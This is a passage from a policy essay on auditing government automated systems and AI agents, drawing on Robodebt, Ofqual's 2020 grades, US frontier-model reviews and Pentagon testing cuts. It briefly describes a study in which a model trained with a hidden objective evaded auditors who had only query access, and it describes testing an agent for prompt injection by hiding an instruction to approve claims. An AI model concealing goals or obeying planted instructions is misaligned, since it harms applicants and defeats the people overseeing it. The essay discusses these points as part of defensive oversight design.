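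The directive's main outside check is peer review. The department must consult at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. The experts may come from a university, a non-governmental organisation, another part of government or a contractor. This is better than the American requirement because the reviewer can come from outside government and the public learns what they found. But the department chooses the expert, and an expert who objects cannot stop the launch.

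Only Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that issued the directive. Unlike an American chief AI officer, departments cannot waive the requirements. They must publish their questionnaire results, so outsiders can at least challenge an implausible answer.

### Income averaging under these rules

Under all four systems, the agency's own description of its software determines how much scrutiny the software gets. An honest agency with harmful software will usually get the right amount, but an agency that is mistaken about its software, or under pressure to launch it, will tend to describe it as simpler or safer than it is and so face less scrutiny. Robodebt would have been hard for these systems to catch, because Human Services told Cabinet that it was not changing how it assessed income.

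The American memo would not have applied to income averaging even if Human Services had been a US federal agency. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules," and dividing someone's annual earnings by 26 is such a rule. The preamble to the European act similarly excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Both definitions would probably also exclude MiDAS's logic trees and Horizon's accounts. They would include the Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases, and perhaps Australia's aged care algorithm, if its weights came from data.

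The exclusion has a practical reason, which is that governments use thousands of simple formulas, and fully assessing each one would take a great deal of time and prevent little harm. But how a system works is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A better test would consider how an error would affect people and how many it could reach before anyone noticed. European data protection law comes closer to this because its limits on solely automated decisions also apply to simple rules. However, it might not have prompted anyone to check averaging against the Social Security Act.

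If Human Services had accurately described its method in a British transparency record, any welfare lawyer who read it could have spotted the averaging. But the standard is aimed at AI, statistical models and complex algorithms, so the department could have argued that simple division did not need a record. It could also have published the record after the first debts went out.

Canada's directive would have had the best chance of catching Robodebt's income averaging before launch. It explicitly covers rules-based systems and requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. Robodebt's effect on people's finances should have put it above Level I, so an outside expert would have had to review it and the department would have had to publish at least a summary. That would have given tribunal members, welfare groups and journalists something to examine before the first letters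 went out.

Even this might not have worked. Australian government lawyers gave the right advice in 2014, but the Canadian directive does not require a department to publish its legal advice or show it to Cabinet. Human Services could also have chosen a data specialist as its peer reviewer and asked only whether the software matched tax records to the right people, and the specialist could truthfully have answered yes.

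## Overseeing advanced AI used by governments

Robodebt's averaging rule could be stated in one sentence, so a lawyer who read it could find the mistake. Governments are now adopting general-purpose models, which can do many tasks their developers never specified. They are also adopting AI agents, which use these models and other tools to carry out multi-step work with little supervision. Nobody has written down all the rules these systems follow, and agencies usually buy them from companies.

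### What changes with general-purpose models

A refusal of benefits needs a basis in statute whether a clerk, a formula or a model prepares it. An agency can also repeat an old mistake in its instructions to a model, for instance by telling it to divide annual earnings by 26 when payslips are missing.

An AI model might average incomes even if the agency never instructed it to. Given an annual total and a form with a box for each fortnight, it could divide by 26 in one case and request payslips in the next. A lawyer who checked only the agency's instructions would miss this, so reviewers also have to read a sample of the decisions.

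A model's answer can also depend on how someone words a question. Two applicants with identical circumstances may get different results because one wrote "I lost my job" and the other wrote "my contract ended". Scattered errors like these are harder to trace to a common cause than the errors a fixed rule produces.

Suppliers often replace or adjust their models, but a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppliers also hold much of the evidence, including the training data and reports of faults from other customers. Subpostmasters had similar trouble getting access to Fujitsu's error logs, but with advanced AI the agency itself may be unable to see the records.

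A 2025 experiment suggests how much this kind of access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can. Four teams are a small sample, but most agencies have only the access that the fourth team had.

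Some errors will also produce no complaint, because the people affected won't know about them. People knew about their Robodebt debts because they received a demand for money. If an AI agent summarises a file for an official and leaves out a medical report, the applicant sees only the official's decision. If it fails to identify that someone qualifies for a second benefit, that person receives no letter.

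### An agency certifies an AI agent

Suppose an agency decides 12,000 housing support applications a month. It buys an AI agent that reads each application, looks up the person's earnings, requests missing documents and drafts a decision with reasons. An official then approves or changes the draft. The agency wants to assure its minister that the agent is lawful, accurate and fair.

The agency first tries the agent on 300 old applications on which two experienced officials separately reached the same decision. The agent makes no serious mistakes. But if it made serious mistakes in 1 per cent of cases, a test of this size would find none about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The agency therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate just under 1 per cent, or nearly 120 serious mistakes a month. The test also leaves out the cases on which the two officials disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

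The agency can also run each case ten times to see whether the result changes, and reword the applications without altering the facts. It can change only an applicant's name or age, much as Lighthouse Reports changed one characteristic at a time in Rotterdam's data. It can test for an attack called prompt injection by hiding an instruction to approve the claim in a document the agent reads.

| Claim | What the agency can test | What it must take on trust |
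|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Its own instructions and a sample of drafts, against the statute | That the reasons in a draft reflect how the model reached its result |
| Accurate | Agreement with officials on past cases | That the supplier has disclosed the faults it knows about |
| Fair | Results when only a name, age or language changes | The supplier's account of its training data |
| Hard to manipulate | Hidden instructions in test documents | That the supplier passes on attacks other customers have reported |
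| Stable | The same test cases, repeated every week | That the model running today is the one it tested |
| Checked by people | How often officials catch mistakes planted in drafts | Very little, because the agency holds this evidence itself |

If a particular version of the agent made no serious mistakes on 300 past cases, the agency could truthfully certify that result, but not that the agent is accurate in general.

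Even the narrower statement goes out of date when the model is updated. If the supplier replaces the model every eight weeks and a full test takes six, the agency will be using a fully tested version only a quarter of the time. It could insist on keeping the old version until it has tested the new one, but it might then wait longer for a security fix. The contract would therefore need an exception for urgent repairs, followed by a quick retest.

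Neither the weekly tests nor appeals would reveal most of the silent errors. To find those, the agency would have to have officials decide a random sample of cases from the complete files, without the agent's summaries, and compare their decisions with the ones it had issued.

### When the judge also builds or buys the system

An outside regulator could check the agency's work, but regulators sometimes have a stake of their own. When England's school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed an algorithm to set the grades. For most classes, the algorithm combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with the school's past results. Ofqual, which normally oversees exam boards, was then vouching for its own method.

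Ofqual tested the method on the 2019 results. Because it had no teachers' rankings for that year, it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which made the method look more accurate than it would be with teachers' rankings. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts, who declined to help because the confidentiality terms would have restricted what they could say afterwards.

Ofqual's algorithm lowered about 39 per cent of A-level grades below the teachers' assessments. Ofqual published the grades on 13 August 2020 and abandoned them four days later, after protests. People noticed the mistake quickly because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. People affected by decisions that an AI agent drafted would have nothing to compare them with.

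The US government has a similar double role with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It judges whether they are dangerous and is also an important customer. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

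Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), engineers from the AI company Anthropic reportedly help the NSA use Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in operations against adversaries. That experience probably makes the NSA a better judge of what a model can do. It also gives the agency a reason to want exclusive access, regardless of what is best for the hospitals and banks that need the model for defence.

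### Export controls against a developer

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by shutting off both models for every customer. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the ban was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

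Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's evidence.

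Commerce partly lifted its restrictions two weeks later. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the department's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could regard such a request as voluntary.

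The government may still have been right about the danger. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. The legal basis looks weaker. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained basis for the action, partly because the administration had withdrawn the rule that would have covered a model's parameters. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

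The Pentagon was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, having labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Commerce's decision. But a government that buys from a developer, fights it in court and controls its releases cannot easily show that each decision rests on safety alone. Such a developer also has a reason to stay quiet if an agency overstates what its product can do.

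### The unpublished testing framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are exempt. Various officials conduct the reviews, and no single office is responsible for them.

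More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued, according to The Next Web, that secrecy protects the biggest developers because smaller ones do not know what standard they will have to meet. This is a form of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, and it could happen even if every official acted honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) accepted in its letter that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

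Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents on 1 September. The group complained that the government had not disclosed which companies were involved or the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little.

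On 30 October, the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement it reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework itself is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages naming the trusted partners. The government says these names come from developers' confidential customer lists.

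The last record is a draft executive order that includes discussion between government offices about legal authority. The government identified it as the document covering the framework's legal basis, and withheld it under an exemption for privileged and deliberative material. Explaining which statute permits the reviews would not help a hacker, though governments do need frank legal advice and should keep attack methods secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

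Civilian agencies may also be losing a source of independent evidence about the models they buy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, had published evaluations of models, including findings of security flaws in those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let the centre publish where possible.

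Even with complete results from the new process, the housing agency would not know whether a model reads the housing rules correctly, because the government's benchmarks measure a model's ability to attack computers. An agency that cited the pre-release review as proof of accuracy would be repeating what Australian ministers did with the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

### Who tests military AI

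The armed forces have had a version of this problem for much longer. Congress created an independent weapons-testing office at the Pentagon in 1983. Senator Warren's office (2025) says this was because of concerns that the services were not testing their weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), mentions failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

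The office, called Operational Test and Evaluation, reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress. The services carry out the tests, and the office oversees them. According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, operational testing assesses whether a weapon meets its technical specifications and whether it will be useful in combat. Engineers would call the second assessment validation, which Glenn's first Robodebt investigation left out.

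In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review had found redundant work that hampered rapid weapons deployment. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones, fell from 126 to 30.

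The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but the average still rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had too much work and had to cover weapons they lacked the expertise to assess. When a support contract stopped, they lost access to test data for about two months. They also had less office space that was secure enough for examining classified programmes.

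The argument for the cut is that faster testing gets better weapons to soldiers sooner. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said the cut could speed up deployment but would risk losing independent oversight. GAO's evidence of greater danger comes largely from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cut, though a year is a short time for such a failure to appear. Its findings about lost data and expertise are firmer because they concern losses that have already happened.

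The office may not oversee a general-purpose model. By law, it oversees major programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that its director or the defense secretary designates. A subscription to a chatbot that helps staff choose targets could affect who is killed but cost far less than a fighter aircraft, and so fall below the thresholds.

Responsibility for testing military AI therefore rests mostly with the organisations that use it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. Two White House officials review the methods before any are published. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use but does not mention the weapons-testing office. It also directs agencies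 to make frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

One of its provisions would also suit civilian agencies. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can materially change a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. With such a clause, the housing agency would know when its test results no longer applied. But the same provision bars companies from disabling these systems, so a developer that discovered a dangerous fault might need the military's permission to switch its model off.

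Military mistakes are especially unlikely to produce complaints. If a model's summary omits a report that a building is full of families, the survivors of an attack on it will probably never learn that software was involved. Even basic facts about military use of AI are hard to obtain. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a news organisation that had asked how senior officials use generative AI and did not get an answer.

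### Duties on developers and on agencies

American states have started to regulate the companies that build frontier models. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

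Federal agencies that deploy the same models have lighter duties in one respect, because an agency's own staff can review its high-impact systems. From 2028, an outside auditor could examine a developer's safety practices in Illinois while a federal benefits office had its own staff review an agent built on that developer's model.

One reason to start with developers is that a fault in one model can affect thousands of customers, and only the developer can retrain it. But an audit of a developer does not cover the agency's instructions, its databases or the statute it applies. The housing agency's agent could refuse people unlawfully even if an audit found no faults with its supplier. The developer and the agency might also each assume that the other has checked the risks of connecting the model to the agency's records.

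*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes labelling audits by how much assurance they provide. The four levels range from a time-limited review to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. An agency buying a model could then see how thorough its supplier's audit had been and which questions to ask the supplier.

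### An auditor with access and its own lawyers

An outside auditor for government AI could be a new body or a division of an existing audit institution. Parliament or Congress would create it by statute and appoint its head for a long fixed term. It would choose which systems to examine, including ones that agencies don't call AI, so that it could audit even a simple formula like Robodebt's.

The auditor would need a legal right to records from suppliers as well as agencies, and a quick way to enforce it in court. Agencies withheld records from GAO's DOGE audit, which suggests that a general right of access is not enough. Agencies could require in every contract that suppliers give the auditor access and let it test the exact version in use. The auditor should also keep its own copy of the test data, because a cancelled contract could otherwise cut off its evidence, as happened at the weapons-testing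 office.

Companies will object that their models are trade secrets and that each extra person with access is a security risk. The auditor could reduce that risk by working on the company's premises with logged access. It would rarely need a model's full parameters to assess a housing agent, and could request them only for systems where a hidden fault would be especially dangerous.

Access to records helps only if reviewers know what to request. A duty of candour would require officials to volunteer any failed test, adverse legal opinion or supplier's warning that bears on a review. Under such a duty, Social Services could not lawfully have withheld its 2014 legal opinion from the Ombudsman. A named senior official should have to sign a statement that the disclosure is complete, with a penalty for knowingly false statements.

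A strict duty to disclose could lead officials to avoid writing down their doubts. The rules could counter this by requiring certain documents before launch, including a legal opinion and the results of specified tests. A missing document would then be a breach in itself.

The auditor should also be able to get legal advice from outside the agency whenever it asks, at the agency's expense. Glenn had no such advice when he had to weigh two conflicting opinions on averaging. The advice would belong to the auditor, so the agency could not keep it in draft or claim privilege over it.

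The shortage of skilled staff is the harder constraint. Few people understand both welfare law and AI agents, and companies can pay them more than governments do. A central auditor could use them efficiently, because many agencies buy the same few models. It could test each model once for common faults and spend the rest of its time on how particular agencies use it. NSPM-11 provides special pay for technical recruits and a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work. Governments could extend these arrangements to auditors. Otherwise, the arrangements would tend to draw skilled people towards the agencies being audited.

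Experts who move between the auditor and industry bring useful knowledge but may hesitate to criticise a future employer. Waiting periods between such jobs help, though long ones make recruitment harder. Publishing the test methods would help more, since academics and smaller companies could then see whether the auditor was testing a large supplier too leniently.

### Money, suspension and secret systems

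The defense secretary could remove most of the weapons-testing office's staff with a memo, even though the office was established by statute, had existed for more than four decades and had a director with access to Congress. Congress has since required him to request enough money for the office to do its job, but he decides how much is enough. The legislators who wrote to him in August 2026 argued that he was not complying.

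It would be safer for the legislature to set the auditor's budget directly for several years at a time and require a minimum number of specialist staff. Alternatively, the auditor could receive a small percentage of what agencies spend on automated systems, so that its budget grows with its workload. The auditor would then benefit slightly from higher spending on AI, but that seems less dangerous than depending on the agencies it examines.

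A power to suspend systems is more controversial, because stopping a useful system also hurts people. Suppose a review of the housing agent takes two months, and the agent would shorten each applicant's wait by five days. Delaying the launch for the review would make 24,000 applicants wait a total of 120,000 extra days. If the agency launched immediately and a flaw wrongly refused 1 per cent of applicants for a year, 1,440 people would be affected, and if each waited 180 days for a correction, they would wait a total of 259,200 days. On these figures, delaying the launch is worthwhile only if the review has at least a 46 per cent chance of preventing such a flaw.

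Many reviews would not meet that standard. The agency could still launch part of the system during the review, letting the agent prepare approvals while staff handle every possible refusal from the original file. Most applicants would then get a faster answer, and few would be exposed to the flaw.

Delay is a much weaker objection to systems that raise debts or accuse people of fraud, because the government is the one waiting. Nobody on benefits would have suffered if Robodebt had sent its first letters two months later. The auditor could therefore have the power to stop new debts, penalties and refusals immediately, while payments continued.

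The action against Anthropic is a warning about how suddenly such a power can disrupt an agency's work. A housing agency whose agent depended on Fable 5 would have needed another way to process claims the next morning. An auditor's suspension order should be temporary, state its reasons and be open to appeal in court within days. The Center for American Progress recommends similar limits, including mandatory disclosure and judicial review, on any presidential power to restrict models. Agencies would also need enough trained staff to work without the software for a while.

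The auditor needs reviewers with security clearances to examine secret systems. The weapons-testing office shows that people outside a programme's chain of command can examine classified work, but that a clearance is of limited use without a secure room. Intelligence agencies will argue that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A small permanent team would keep that risk low. Because the reviewers could not publish most of their findings, they should be able to take an unresolved objection to a legislative committee with the same clearances.

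The public could still get a short statement of what kind of system the team examined, which standard it used, and whether the agency accepted its recommendations. US law already requires the weapons-testing office to give Congress an unclassified version of its reports. But by 31 July 2026 the annual reports, all unclassified, had disappeared from the office's website. The legislature should therefore publish the auditor's statements itself, on a site that the agencies under review do not run.
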